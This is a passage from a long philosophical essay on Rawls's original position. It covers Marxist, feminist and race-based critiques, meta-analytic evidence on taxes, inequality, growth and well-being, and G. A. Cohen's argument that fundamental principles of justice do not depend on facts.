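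All three claims look empirical, but the word "acceptable" also raises a moral question. Slave-owners found abolition unacceptable, and hardly anyone thinks this counted against it. Rawls asks the parties to imagine a society that already follows their principles, whose members have grown up under them. He doesn't claim that people who have gained from injustice would find justice easy to accept. If industrialists need power so badly because they have spent their lives competing for it, a society where property is widely owned might produce few people like them. Marxists would find this hard to deny, since they usually hold that institutions shape character.

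Rawls took the claim about a ruling class seriously. Freiman, in *Equal Political Liberties*, quotes his statement of the objection that people with greater wealth and position "usually control political life". Edmundson (2014), in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, calls this the "fact of domination" and reads the guarantee of fair value for the political liberties as Rawls's answer to it. Besides rules that keep money out of politics, Rawls wanted institutions that prevent very large fortunes from building up, above all where their owners might come to control politics. He later rejected welfare-state capitalism mainly because it does not even try to guarantee fair value. The parties can therefore know that great wealth tends to bring political control, and can choose principles that limit it.

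*Réplica a una crítica marxista del Principio de Diferencia de John Rawls* (Morales, 2013) defends Rawls in a similar way against Kai Nielsen and C. B. Macpherson. They argued that the difference principle accepts social classes and therefore exploitation. Morales answers that Rawls means only that some people will have more income or authority than others, which Nielsen expects in a Marxist society too. He adds that if Rawls's views about economic organisation were mistaken, Rawls's followers could replace them and keep the theory.

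The reply to Miller works if class conflict comes from particular institutions. If every industrial economy produces a class that will not tolerate the difference principle, no society could keep to it, and the parties should reject it. Marxists who expect a classless society don't believe that such a class is inevitable, though a pessimist about human ambition might. The reply is also little help in getting from a class society to a just one, because the people with the most to lose would have the most power to prevent the change.

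### Gender and the family

Susan Moller Okin thought Rawls's method was sound, but in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) she complained that he hardly seemed to notice how "deeply and pervasively gender-structured" modern liberal societies are. In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls did not list sex among the facts that the veil hides. He described the parties as heads of families and assumed that the family was a just institution.

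In Okin's version of the original position, the parties don't know their own sex, but they do know that women "have been and continue to be the less advantaged sex" in many respects. Someone who may turn out to be a woman in such a society has good reason to care who looks after the children and who earns the money. Okin kept Rawls's principles but concluded that, consistently applied, they require an end to the division of labour by gender.

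Few people would dispute her factual premise, but they disagree about the moral question of whether principles of justice should govern how a couple divides its work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* sets out Rawls's answer. His principles do not apply directly inside the family, but they guarantee women the same liberties and opportunities as men, and no family member may take these away. He agreed that raising children is socially necessary work and that women had long done an unjust share of it. The law, he wrote, should treat a wife who does this work as entitled to an equal share of her husband's earnings during the marriage. But he thought freedom of association leaves couples to divide the work as they like.

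Rawls thus accepted Okin's fact and offered compensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he left unclear whether a wife could enforce her share before a divorce. This matters because money she can claim only by leaving does little for her while she stays.

### Are facts about domination general facts?

Charles Mills wanted political philosophers to start from societies as they have been. Rawls lets people behind the veil of ignorance know general facts about society, and Mills (2013), in *The domination contract*, says that the historic subordination of half the human race was "surely 'general' enough to have made the cut". He modelled his own contract on Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 discourse on inequality, in which the rich persuade the poor to accept laws that promise to protect everyone but make the advantages of the rich permanent. Carole Pateman had described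 a "sexual contract" between men at the expense of women, and Mills described a "racial contract" between whites at the expense of everyone else. People behind his version of the veil know that their society rests on such arrangements and that they may turn out to be among the victims, and they choose principles for dismantling those arrangements.

Rawls's rule excludes more facts about domination than Mills allows. Since the veil hides history, the parties are not allowed to know that most societies have subordinated women, even though that is a broad statement. They are allowed to know general facts about how domination works, such as the social-scientific law that groups with unchecked power over others tend to write the rules in their own favour and come to believe that they deserve their position. They can know this without having heard of the Atlantic slave trade, and it gives them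 a strong reason to insist on equal liberties. The historical record is most of the evidence for the law, so the theorist has to know it even if the parties do not.

Rawls expected that race would not put any group at a disadvantage in a society that secured equal liberties and fair opportunity. Basevich explains in *Rawls and Racial Justice* that he named class of birth, native talent, and luck as the three things that could still produce inequality there. Henry Richardson disputes the prediction about race. He argues that new kinds of domination could grow out of snobbery and exclusive social networks even under just laws, since the basic liberties protect people's choices about where to live and whom to befriend. Basevich replies that Rawls's basic structure includes more than law, and that a just state could use civic education to counter prejudice. Social science has not settled whether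 this would be enough. If it would not, the parties have a reason to want principles that also address informal exclusion.

Erin Kelly would go further and tell the parties about their own society's history of war and domination. She keeps Rawls's two principles but reads them as principles for repairing damaged relations. Basevich objects that the parties would no longer choose from a position of equality once they knew about deep inequalities of power. That objection does not seem right, because people who know that their society has a racial hierarchy, but not their own race, still can't favour themselves. A stronger objection to Kelly's proposal is that the resulting principles might suit only societies with a similar past.

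Mills also objected on moral grounds that Rawls describes a society with no history of injustice, when the urgent task is to repair societies that have one. As he put it, preventing a disease is generally different from curing it. If a country once took one group's land, the difference principle would raise the incomes of the victims' descendants who are now among the poorest, but a descendant with an average income would receive nothing for the theft.

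Rawls's defenders answer that people need principles of justice to recognise the theft as unjust, and can then work out what the country owes. Tommie Shelby adds that convictions about slavery and segregation already help to test the principles, because if the original position turned out to permit segregation, people would conclude that it was set up wrongly. Basevich thinks that Shelby takes too much for granted about the convictions people hold, and wants people seeking reflective equilibrium to consult traditions such as black radicalism, whose thinkers have thought hardest about racial injustice. These replies make a good case that Rawls's theory can condemn racial injustice. They give much less guidance on what a country should do for its victims, so Mills is right that the theory is incomplete, although this does not show that the parties would choose the wrong principles.

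### Forrester and the post-war decades

The historian Katrina Forrester argues, in *In the Shadow of Justice* (2019), that Rawls's theory still carries the assumptions of the period in which he developed it. She lists these as "potential value consensus, continued growth, and lasting stability" (quoted in The New Rambler's *Political Philosophy and the Search for the Possible*), and calls *A Theory of Justice* an "encyclopedia of postwar Anglophone thought" (quoted in the review *Specter of Liberal Egalitarianism*). Finlayson points out in *Rules of the Game* that much of the theory was in place by 1957, and that by the time *A Theory of Justice* appeared, the Vietnam War and other crises had put theories of growth and consensus in doubt.

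A theory's origin does not make it false, so Forrester's history counts against Rawls only where his argument depends on an assumption of the time. His argument does not strictly require continued growth, since he was content for a just society to stop growing. But growth makes the difference principle much easier to accept. Suppose two equal groups have incomes of 10 and 40, and the government wants to raise the poorer group to 20. If the economy grows by 2% a year for twenty years, the richer group can still rise to 54. Without growth, it has to fall to 30. Lomasky's doubts about the better off would be much more serious in the society without growth.

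Employment is a clearer case. Udell (2018), in *Rawls, Libertarianism, and the Employment Problem*, notes that *A Theory of Justice* mentions full employment only once, as something a branch of government tries to bring about. Rawls took the idea from the mainstream economics of his day, which combined Keynes's policies for managing demand with the standard theory of markets. Economists began to turn against that combination around 1968. If governments cannot be relied on to keep everyone in work, unemployment is more than a technical problem. Udell therefore adds employment to the primary goods and argues that the parties would then adopt a further principle guaranteeing a job to anyone who wants one.

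This may be the best example of a change in economic assumptions leading to different principles. Udell's argument also assumes that work matters greatly to people's self-respect, but Rawls agreed and later said that society should act as employer of last resort. In *Rawlsian Justice and Preferences Over Work*, Bradford similarly complains that Rawls borrowed an economic theory that ignores people's preferences about the work they do. Rawls's parties therefore care how much people receive but not how the economy organises their work.

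Udell thinks that the economics of the time also affected which principles Rawls considered. Like most economists of the day, Rawls did not treat laissez-faire as a serious rival. Under his rule about uncontroversial science, the parties believe whatever experts currently agree on, which makes this kind of influence likely. Keynesian policies for full employment would have passed that test far more easily in 1960 than in 1985.

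### Critics on both sides

Lomasky and Miller reach opposite political conclusions from nearly the same psychological premise. Both appeal to the strains of commitment to argue that the better off would not keep to the difference principle. Lomasky concludes that justice should require less of them, while a Marxist concludes that a just society would have no such class. The disagreement here is over whether the resistance of the better off deserves any respect, which is a moral question rather than a factual one about society. So the two arguments don't show that the principles chosen in the original position simply reflect the social theory one assumes.

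Still, Lomasky and Miller have found the same weak point in Rawls's argument. Rawls needs the better off to support institutions that keep their incomes lower than they could otherwise be, and he expects them to do so mainly because he thinks people respond to fair treatment with loyalty. He can exclude Lomasky's claims about markets and Miller's claims about class as too controversial for the parties to use, but his own expectation about the better off is also too controversial for them to use.

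Van Schoelandt says that even small disagreements about the information in the original position lead to tremendous differences in the principles. That is a fair claim about economic shares, but it overstates the differences over basic liberties. Lomasky once stated a first principle in almost the same words as Rawls, but wanted more liberties on the list. Okin kept both principles, and Mills, according to Basevich, also endorsed equal basic liberties. People with very different theories of society seem to want those liberties, perhaps because they fear being at someone else's mercy, whoever they expect to hold power.

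## What does the evidence say about equality, growth and well-being?

Lomasky and Miller both drew conclusions from untested claims about what the better off would accept. Some of Rawls's other premises are easier to check, because economists and psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to taxes, whether unequal countries grow more slowly, and whether people in them are less happy. The most useful summaries are meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They can correct for publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals prefer to report some results, usually statistically significant ones, over others.

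Most of this research measures inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all the income. The parties care instead about how much the least advantaged have. In the earlier example of two groups of equal size, the Gini is 0 when both receive 10, 18 when they receive 14 and 30, and 32 when they receive 13 and 60. The Gini rises at both steps, although the first step makes everyone better off and the second makes the poorer group worse off. So a finding that inequality is good or bad for a country is of limited use to the parties until they know what happens to the people at the bottom.

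### Taxes and work

Rawls's case for permitting inequality depends on people producing more when they can keep more of what they earn. The usual measure of this response is the elasticity of taxable income, *e* in the earlier tax example. In *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, Neisser (2021) collected 1,720 estimates from 61 studies, about half of them for the United States. The average estimate was 0.287 for income before tax deductions and 0.403 for income after them.

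The two averages differ because people can respond to a tax rise without working less. They can pay more into a pension, give more to charity, claim doubtful expenses, or move income to a year or category with a lower rate. The after-deductions figure includes all these responses. The before-deductions figure comes closer to measuring real work, though it is still affected by income that people illegally hide.

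This matters for the production curve because a surgeon who operates less in response to a tax reduces production, while one who finds a new deduction performs the same operations and pays less tax. The government could prevent that loss of revenue by abolishing the deduction. The higher elasticity is therefore partly a result of tax law, and legislators who wanted to do the most for the least advantaged could lower it. Neisser likewise concludes that these elasticities depend on the tax system and the surrounding economy.

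The estimates behind these averages vary widely. After allowing for the methods that researchers used, Neisser found average elasticities from 0.053 to 0.120 before deductions and from 0.074 to 0.827 after them. The effect is hard to estimate largely because top incomes may already be growing for other reasons when a government cuts top tax rates, and a careless researcher would attribute that growth to the tax cut. Researchers try to remove such trends by controlling for people's past incomes. One common way of doing this produces after-deductions elasticities 0.37 lower, on average, than a simpler way, and it remains unclear which is right.

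Most studies also follow people for only a few years. Kleven, Kreiner and colleagues (2023), in *Micro vs Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, argue that this is too short for salaried professionals, whose extra effort is rewarded later, through a promotion or an offer from another employer. They studied a 2009 Danish reform that cut the top marginal tax rate by about 11 percentage points. The average response was small, an elasticity of roughly 0.2. People who stayed in the same job did not respond, while those who changed firm or occupation had an elasticity of about 0.5. Since only a minority change jobs in any one year, Kleven and colleagues take 0.5 as the long-run figure for everyone.

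People who change jobs may be more ambitious than people who don't. Kleven and colleagues therefore looked separately at workers who had to change jobs because of mass layoffs, and found similar responses. This makes the long-run figure fairly convincing for well-paid Danish employees, but it may not hold for cleaners or shop assistants, whose pay depends less on promotion.

The table puts these figures into the earlier tax example, in which a flat tax pays for an equal grant to everyone.

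| Source of the elasticity | Elasticity | Tax rate that maximises the floor | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neisser, lowest adjusted average before deductions | 0.053 | 95% | 81 |
| Kleven and colleagues, short run | 0.2 | 83% | 58 |
| Neisser, simple average before deductions | 0.287 | 78% | 51 |
| Neisser, simple average after deductions | 0.403 | 71% | 43 |
| Kleven and colleagues, long run | 0.5 | 67% | 38 |
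| Neisser, highest adjusted average after deductions | 0.827 | 55% | 28 |

If a decent life costs 40, as supposed earlier, a society following the difference principle can provide it at the short-run Danish elasticity but not at the long-run one. The exact figures are unreliable because the example applies one elasticity to everyone and to every tax rate. The studies also cover ordinary reforms, and an 11-point cut in Denmark is poor evidence of how people would respond to a flat tax of 95%.

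Economists who model whole economies often assume much stronger responses. According to Kleven and colleagues, the tax rate on top American earners that raises the most revenue is close to 80% if the elasticity is 0.2, but only 40% if it is 1. With their own long-run elasticity, the rate is about 57%. These rates differ from those in the table because the formula for top earners also takes account of how incomes are spread out at the top.

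Some of the evidence for strong responses also looks inflated. *Intertemporal Substitution in Labor Supply* (Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 700 estimates of a related quantity, people's willingness to work more at times when work pays better. The average is 0.5, both for hours worked and for whether people work at all, and the paper concludes that publication bias exaggerates this average.

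Rawls's assumption that people respond to incentives at all is well supported. It is less certain that his two principles would secure a decent minimum. In a country not much richer than the minimum requires, the answer could depend on which credible estimate the parties used. In a rich country with few deductions, the principles would probably secure it.

### Does inequality slow growth?

*Redistribution, Inequality, and Growth* (Ostry, Berg and Tsangarides, 2014), from the International Monetary Fund, is the best-known challenge to the assumption, once common among economists, that governments had to choose between equality and growth. Ostry, Berg and Tsangarides tried to separate the effect of inequality from the effect of the taxes and transfers that reduce it. They measured redistribution as the difference between each country's Gini before taxes and transfers and its Gini afterwards.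 Using 828 observations, they then related redistribution and the Gini after taxes and transfers to growth over the next five years.

Ostry and colleagues estimated that annual growth is about half a percentage point lower in a country with a Gini of 42 than in one with a Gini of 37, if both have the same initial income and redistribute the same amount. Redistribution had almost no direct effect on growth. By these estimates, a government that reduced inequality through taxes would, on average, raise growth, and only very heavy redistribution showed any sign of harming it. They admitted that data on redistribution were scarce and unreliable, and that this might be why they found no direct effect.

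The data had serious problems. Jäntti, Pirttilä and Rönkkö (2020), in *Redistribution, inequality, and growth revisited*, note that poor countries rarely measure incomes both before and after tax, so the database relies on estimates for the missing figures, sometimes borrowed from other countries or decades. Some of the results are hard to believe. In Malawi, redistribution supposedly reduced the Gini by 24 points in 1980 but by only 1 point in 2005, which would mean that one of the world's poorest countries had a large welfare state in 1980 and had lost it by 2005.

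Jäntti and colleagues used a database without such estimates, which left them with 143 observations, hardly any of them from Africa. In the basic model, each extra Gini point went with 0.125 percentage points less growth a year, compared with 0.143 before. The change is small, but with so few observations the new figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they added education and other influences on growth, the estimate fell to almost nothing. In some versions of the model, redistribution went with slower growth, though they advise against reading much into that. Their reanalysis removes most of the support for the IMF result but does not establish the opposite.

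Better data would not settle whether inequality affects growth, because growth can also affect inequality, and a third factor can affect both. When the Soviet Union collapsed, for instance, inequality in Eastern Europe rose sharply, and the economies recovered a few years later. In a statistical analysis that doesn't account for the fall of communism, inequality will appear to have been good for growth.

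The IMF economists tried to deal with this by taking instruments from each country's own past. An instrument is something that affects inequality and is connected with growth only through inequality. The method works only if the instruments predict inequality well. Kraay (2015), in *Weak instruments in growth regressions*, checked four studies that used the same technique and all found that inequality strongly harmed growth. Their instruments were weak, and once Kraay allowed for this, the results were compatible with a wide range of effects, both harmful and beneficial.

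The most recent meta-analysis, Capretti and Tonni's *Income Inequality and Economic Growth* (2026), gives a more definite average. It pooled 531 estimates from 33 articles published between 1994 and 2025. On average, one extra Gini point is associated with 0.019 percentage points less growth a year, or 0.016 after correcting for publication bias. Capretti and Tonni found that journals favour statistically significant results, whether positive or negative. Results well short of significance were about 40% as likely to be published as clearly significant ones.

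An effect of 0.019 is very small. If a country growing at 2% a year lowered its Gini by 5 points, it would be about 3% richer after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. With the half-point gain in annual growth that Ostry and colleagues estimated, it would be about 16% richer.

Even the small average may not reflect one underlying effect. In Capretti and Tonni's analysis, studies that compare each country with itself over time give estimates about 0.13 higher than other studies do, more than six times the size of the average effect. Estimates are also about 0.024 higher for rich countries, which is enough to cancel the average or slightly reverse it. Two of the included studies have average effects of 0.150 and −0.152, so someone who read only one of them could confidently conclude that the effect is positive or that it is negative, depending on which they read.

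This evidence seems to weaken Brennan's objection to the difference principle. His objection requires that committing to a high floor slows growth substantially, and the earlier example assumed a growth gap of one percentage point a year. If the average estimate held at every level of inequality, two countries would have to differ by about 53 Gini points to produce a gap that size, and the more equal country would be the one growing faster. Brennan could reply that his argument is about taxes rather than inequality, but the evidence on taxes doesn't help him much either. For corporate taxes, Gechert and Heimberger (2021), in *Do corporate tax cuts boost economic growth?*, pooled 441 estimates from 42 studies and found that researchers were more likely to report results in which tax cuts raise growth. After correcting for this, they could not rule out that corporate tax cuts have no effect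 on growth.

Rawls's defenders still can't claim that equality pays for itself, because the extra growth, if it exists at all, is a tenth of a percentage point, too little for a country to expect to finance its welfare state. The parties would do best not to assume that redistribution generally slows growth or speeds it up, and to leave the question to legislators who know their own economy.

### Inequality or poverty?

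Inequality could slow growth because some people are very rich or because some are very poor. If poor families can't borrow to educate their children, the economy loses talent, and it would lose just as much if the rich had less money but the poor had no more. Capretti and Tonni describe research by Marrero and Servén that found inequality affected growth only through its association with poverty. They also cite Voitchovsky's finding that inequality near the top of the distribution can promote growth, while inequality near the bottom harms it.

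If poverty is what harms growth, the growth evidence gives the parties a good reason to guarantee a minimum income but much less reason to limit inequality above that minimum. The evidence would then support restricted utility about as well as it supports the difference principle.

The parties would learn more from research on how fast poor people's incomes grow. In *Inequality is bad for growth of the poor*, van der Weide and Milanovic conclude that inequality slows the growth of poor people's incomes but not of rich people's. National averages can hide this effect because the rich receive so much of the income. The finding gives the parties a more direct reason to limit inequality than evidence about total output does, but they could not treat it as settled when researchers disagree even about the much simpler question of total growth.

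### Are people in unequal societies less happy?

Rawls thought that large inequalities could damage people's self-respect and cause envy. The most popular modern version of this idea is in *The Spirit Level* (2009), by the epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett. They compared rich countries with one another, and American states with one another, and found that more unequal places tended to have worse health and more social problems. They attributed much of this to anxiety about status, which they thought affects people well above the poverty line.

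Comparisons of rich countries have few data points, and the countries differ in many ways besides inequality. Later researchers therefore turned to surveys of individuals. Sommet and Elliot (2022), in *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*, combined county Gini coefficients with responses from more than 13,000 people in an American survey, and from three further samples of over 3,000 people each who were interviewed repeatedly for the same survey. They concluded that the effects of local inequality on happiness and self-rated health were equivalent to zero. This is a stronger claim than failing to find an effect, because it requires testing whether any effect is smaller than the smallest one worth caring about.

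Counties are a good place to test Rawls's expectation that people compare themselves mostly with those around them. If seeing richer neighbours made people miserable, the effect should appear at the county level, although rich and poor residents may live in separate neighbourhoods and rarely meet.

In November 2025 Sommet and four colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis in *Nature*. It covered 168 studies and more than 11 million people, and found no reliable link between inequality and either well-being or mental health, according to Human Progress' *Economic inequality does not equate to poor well being or mental health*. A 2026 post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, *Economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being*, treats the result as a correction to a "nearly standard claim" that inequality makes people feel worse off.

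In the passage that Human Progress quotes, *Nature* adds that living in a place with large gaps between rich and poor "does not affect these outcomes". That goes a bit beyond the evidence, because inequality could have an effect even if the studies find no correlation. Unequal places are often big cities with plenty of good jobs, for instance, and the jobs might make people happier while the inequality makes them less happy. Still, 168 studies cover many different places, and it would be an odd coincidence if the two effects cancelled out everywhere.

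Earlier, smaller reviews did find a link between income inequality and worse mental health. *Income inequality and mental illness-related morbidity and resilience* pooled nine studies and reported a difference of 0.06 standard deviations for mental disorders in general and 0.12 for depression. A difference of 0.06 means that a random person from a more unequal place would have worse mental health than a random person from a more equal place about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* cites another review that pooled twelve studies and found a 19% higher risk of depression in more unequal populations. If 10 in 100 people were depressed in a more equal society, about 12 in 100 would be depressed in a more unequal one. That would be a lot of people in a large country, but the much bigger meta-analysis deserves more weight.

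The answer may also depend on how rich a country is. *Inequality and Social Rank* reports that recent large studies find no discernible effect of inequality on well-being in rich countries and possibly a positive effect in poorer ones. Perhaps people in poor countries see others succeed and think they could get ahead too. In Poland, the correlation between inequality and well-being changed sign over time. The main finding of *Inequality and Social Rank*, however, is that a rise in income adds more to life satisfaction in more equal countries. If so, giving the poorest an extra thousand dollars would improve their welfare more in an equal society than in an unequal one, and an index of primary goods that counted only the money would not capture this difference.

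Research on physical health is no more settled. *Is the mediating effect of psychosocial stress on the income–health relationship* describes a study of 26 European countries that found no relationship between income inequality and life expectancy. It also describes a study of four countries that found more bodily inflammation among people in the more unequal ones. *The Spirit Level* also covered matters that surveys of happiness leave out, such as crime, so the new meta-analysis does not refute every correlation in the book. But the meta-analysis does count against the book's explanation, because if anxiety about status were harming people's health, we would expect them to report more distress.

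Even a solid link between inequality and bad health might not mean that inequality itself harms health. Suppose that money improves the health of the poor more than the health of the rich, and that nobody cares what anyone else has. Moving money from rich to poor would then raise average health, and more equal countries would be healthier than others with the same average income. The cause would be the absolute incomes of the poor, which the difference principle already counts. To isolate the effect of absolute income, researchers need to follow people whose own incomes change. *How do income changes impact on mental health and wellbeing* pools studies that do this, with about 259,000 people in the analysis of income gains and 228,000 in the analysis of losses.

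The survey evidence supports one of Rawls's premises and weakens another. He expected people in his just society to feel little excusable envy, which critics have doubted. If people in today's unequal countries are no less happy than people in equal ones, the moderate inequalities he had in mind should be bearable. But the same evidence makes it harder to believe his prediction that welfare states that don't limit inequality will produce a demoralised underclass, at least within the range of inequality found in existing countries.

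A defender of Rawls can answer that these are averages over whole populations. The underclass Rawls worried about might be only a tenth of the people, and their misery would hardly affect the average. Happiness is also not the same as self-respect. A man who has given up on politics and expects nothing from his society may tell an interviewer that he is pretty happy, and Rawls would still think that something had gone wrong. This is a fair answer, but the best available evidence still doesn't support Rawls's prediction.

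### Does wealth turn into political influence?

Rawls needs institutions that can prevent rich citizens from buying political power. Comparisons between countries provide only indirect evidence on whether this is possible. A common theory holds that inequality limits itself in a democracy, because when most voters earn less than the average, they gain from redistribution and can vote for it. Economists such as Joseph Stiglitz object that this fails if the rich have more influence than their votes give them.

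Ostry and colleagues found that redistribution increases when incomes before tax become more unequal. A rise in the pre-tax Gini from 45 to 51 goes with about 3 points more redistribution, offsetting roughly half of the rise. The response is stronger among the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) than elsewhere. This would be surprising if the rich simply dictated policy.

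The result is weaker than it looks. A progressive tax takes more from the rich when they earn more, so redistribution goes up even if voters and politicians do nothing. Survey errors can also make inequality before tax and redistribution seem to rise together. Ostry and colleagues calculate redistribution by subtracting the Gini after tax from the Gini before tax, so a survey that overstates the Gini before tax overstates redistribution as well. The doubts about filled-in data apply here too.

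In the decades before their study, however, inequality before tax rose in OECD countries and redistribution did not keep pace, so inequality after tax rose as well. The rich may have blocked higher taxes, but voters may also have cared more about other issues or believed that higher taxes would hurt them.

Redistribution is a poor measure of what Rawls calls the fair value of political liberty. A billionaire could pay very high taxes and still choose the parties' candidates, and citizens with equal influence could vote for low taxes. A better test would take proposals on which rich and poor people disagree, count how often each side prevails, and see whether the gap shrinks in countries that limit donations or fund political parties from taxes. The last step matters most for Rawls, because he denied only that wealth must bring power, not that it does so under existing institutions.

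The parties can safely believe that wealth often brings political influence, which gives them a reason to protect the political liberties explicitly. They can't assume that Rawls's remedies would work or fail.

### When the accepted figure is wrong

Rawls lets the parties use uncontroversial scientific conclusions, but experts can agree on a wrong figure. In *Conventional wisdom, meta-analysis, and research revision in economics*, Gechert, Mey and colleagues (2024) compared 24 influential meta-analyses with what economists had previously accepted. They took the accepted figures from well-known papers and reviews, the simple average of published estimates, and the answers of the language model GPT-4. In 17 of the 24 cases, the corrected effect was much closer to zero than the accepted figure or had the opposite sign. The typical reduction was between 45% and 60%.

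Parties who relied on accepted figures would therefore often believe in effects about twice as large as the real ones. Strict equality of income is a bad choice whether the elasticity is 0.4 or 0.2, because people respond to incentives in both cases. The error matters more for the claim that the two principles secure a decent minimum, which depends on the size of the effect.

The theorist can't solve the problem by telling the parties to halve every published number. Neisser found that selective reporting biases estimates of before-deductions elasticities upwards, but biases after-deductions estimates in both directions, mostly downwards. Halving the after-deductions average of 0.403 would probably move it away from the truth.

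## Should principles of justice depend on facts at all?

If experts agree on a wrong figure, Rawls's parties may choose the wrong principles. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that such a mistake could lead a society to adopt bad rules but could not change what justice is, because the most basic principles of justice do not depend on facts. He argued this in the article "Facts and Principles" (2003) and developed the argument in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008).

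Rawls thought principles of justice should depend on facts. Kofman (2012) reports in *How Insensitive* that Rawls thought only "the conditions of our life as we know it" can justify a conception of justice. Principles that held in every possible world would belong to what Rawls called the ethics of creation, the study of which world a god ought to make. He thought this was beyond human understanding.

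### Cohen's argument

Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, sets out Cohen's definitions and premises. A principle is a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. A fact is any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Cohen calls a principle fact-sensitive if its justification depends on some factual claim. His argument has three premises:

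1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation includes or implies a more ultimate principle, which a person could go on holding even if they stopped believing the fact.
3. The series of explanations comes to an end.

Cohen concludes that anyone who holds a fact-sensitive principle is committed to at least one principle that no fact supports. His own example concerns a woman who believes in keeping promises:

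- **Principle:** We should keep our promises.
- **Fact:** People can pursue their projects only if others keep their promises to them.
- **Further principle:** We should help people to pursue their projects.
- **Fact:** People can be happy only if they can pursue their projects.
- **Final principle:** We should promote people's happiness.

Suppose someone keeps her promises because breaking them would harm other people's projects. If she found out that broken promises did no such harm, she might stop caring about promises, but she would have no reason to stop helping people with their projects. If she then found out that people are just as happy without projects, she could stop helping with them and still want people to be happy. She may not base the principle of promoting happiness on any fact.

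Cohen gave two reasons why the series must end. An endless one would need something like an infinite number of principles, and a person who could never finish it would not know why she holds the principles she does. Ypi (2012) compares the series to Plato's Third Man problem. If large things are large because they share in a Form of largeness, and the Form is itself large, we seem to need a second Form to explain what the first has in common with the things, and so on without end. Cohen can reply that his question comes up only when somebody cites a fact in support of a principle, so it does not come up once she reaches a principle for which she cites no fact.

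Cohen doesn't claim that people learn principles before facts, or that the final principles in such a series are true. People also need facts to apply these principles. For example, nobody can promote happiness without knowing what makes people happy. Estlund (2016), in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, makes this point by saying that a principle may operate on facts without resting on them.

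### Rules of regulation

Rawls's parties use general facts to choose the two principles, so those principles are fact-sensitive. Cohen inferred that they cannot be fundamental principles of justice, and that the original position yields at best what he called rules of regulation. A society adopts such rules, by law or by custom, for the sake of their effects. It is sensible for people choosing them to consider the rules' drawbacks and whether anyone will follow them, as well as justice, but their choice does not determine what justice is.

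Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)*, quotes Cohen as conceding that the original position, or something like it, "might be the right procedure for generating rules of regulation". Cohen had other doubts about the procedure, but his main complaint was that Rawls treated the answer to "which rules should we adopt?" as the answer to "what is justice?"

Cohen was a luck egalitarian: he thought inequalities unjust unless they result from people's own choices. But he said it would be "insane" to organise a society with no other norm in mind. He argued that incentives, stability and publicity are reasons for adopting rules, and that Rawls was wrong to let them determine what justice is.

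Bertram (2009) recalls in *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* that the book opens with incentives, using the example of Nigel Lawson's tax cuts. In 1988 Lawson, the British finance minister, cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. People defend such cuts by saying that the talented will work harder and everyone will gain. In the earlier example, two groups of equal size each receive 10 under equal pay, or 14 and 30 if the better off can earn more. But if the better off were willing to produce as much for the same pay as everyone else, the total of 44 would give each group 22. The poorer group gets 14 instead of 22 only because the better off are unwilling to do this.

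A government that cannot change their minds may do well to allow 14 and 30. Cohen argued that it would then be adopting a sensible rule for people who are not acting as justice requires. But he accepted that everyone has the right to be more than "an engine for the welfare of other people" (quoted in Kofman), and he did not blame citizens for inequalities that are unavoidable for purely organisational reasons.

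Cohen also noticed that Rawls defended the difference principle by predicting that inequalities would not be excessive. If every inequality that helps the worst off is just, it is hard to see what could make one excessive. So Rawls seems to have relied on a belief in equality that doesn't come from the parties' choice.

According to Johannsen, Cohen undermines one of his earlier criticisms of Rawls when he claims that the difference principle is only a rule for regulating society. Cohen had argued that citizens who accept the principle must, to be consistent, apply it to their own pay demands. That argument fails if the principle is only such a rule. Cohen could still criticise highly paid people on his own egalitarian grounds, but he could no longer accuse Rawls of inconsistency.

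Rawls favours principles that people will come to support once they live under them. Cohen thinks this stability is a good reason to adopt a rule, but not evidence that the rule is just. Suppose a fair division would provoke constant resistance from a powerful group, while a slightly unfair one would last for generations. A society might reasonably choose the unfair division. In a comment on Mandle's second post, Bertram suggests Cohen would say that people who give up some fairness for a lot of stability should be clear that they are doing so, and shouldn't call the result fair.

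Publicity, the requirement that everyone can know the principles and tell whether others are following them, raises the same issue. Perhaps justice requires higher pay for people who find their work more unpleasant. Nobody could check how unpleasant people find their work, and people would exaggerate, so a society might pay everyone by the hour instead. On Cohen's account, hourly pay would be a workable substitute for what justice requires.

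Cohen made a similar argument about cost, which Estlund explains with a simplified example. A government compensates people whose homes are damaged by storms. If it pays for everything, some owners will neglect their roofs at the expense of those who take care. Making each claimant pay the first $200 discourages this, but only crudely. Inspecting every house and adjusting each payment to the care its owner took would be fairer but very expensive. Cohen expects the parties to choose the $200 rule. He can agree with their choice and still hold that the inspections would be more just.

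### Structure and justification

Rawls's defenders often describe him as a constructivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) explains constructivism as the view that certain principles are sound because a suitable procedure would produce them. It compares such principles to speed limits. A motorist has a reason to drive below the limit because of who set it and how, whether or not that exact number is the best. An intuitionist, by contrast, trusts a procedure only if it tends to give answers that are correct independently of the procedure. Rawls designed the original position around ideas of the person and of society that he took as given rather than constructed.

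Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism* (2008), argue that Cohen's thesis concerns the logical structure of principles, while constructivists have a view about how to justify them. They accept that the series ends in a principle that no fact supports, but they think this may be a methodological principle, which tells people how to arrive at principles and not how to act. Their version of the series runs as follows:

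- **Principle:** We ought to act on the principles that a constructivist procedure delivers.
- **Fact:** Such a procedure is the best way to justify principles without assuming that independent moral facts exist.
- **Further principle:** We ought not to base principles on independent moral facts.
- **Fact:** Nobody has a compelling proof that such facts exist, or that they don't.
- **Final principle:** When we construct theories, we ought not to assume more than we can plausibly claim to know.

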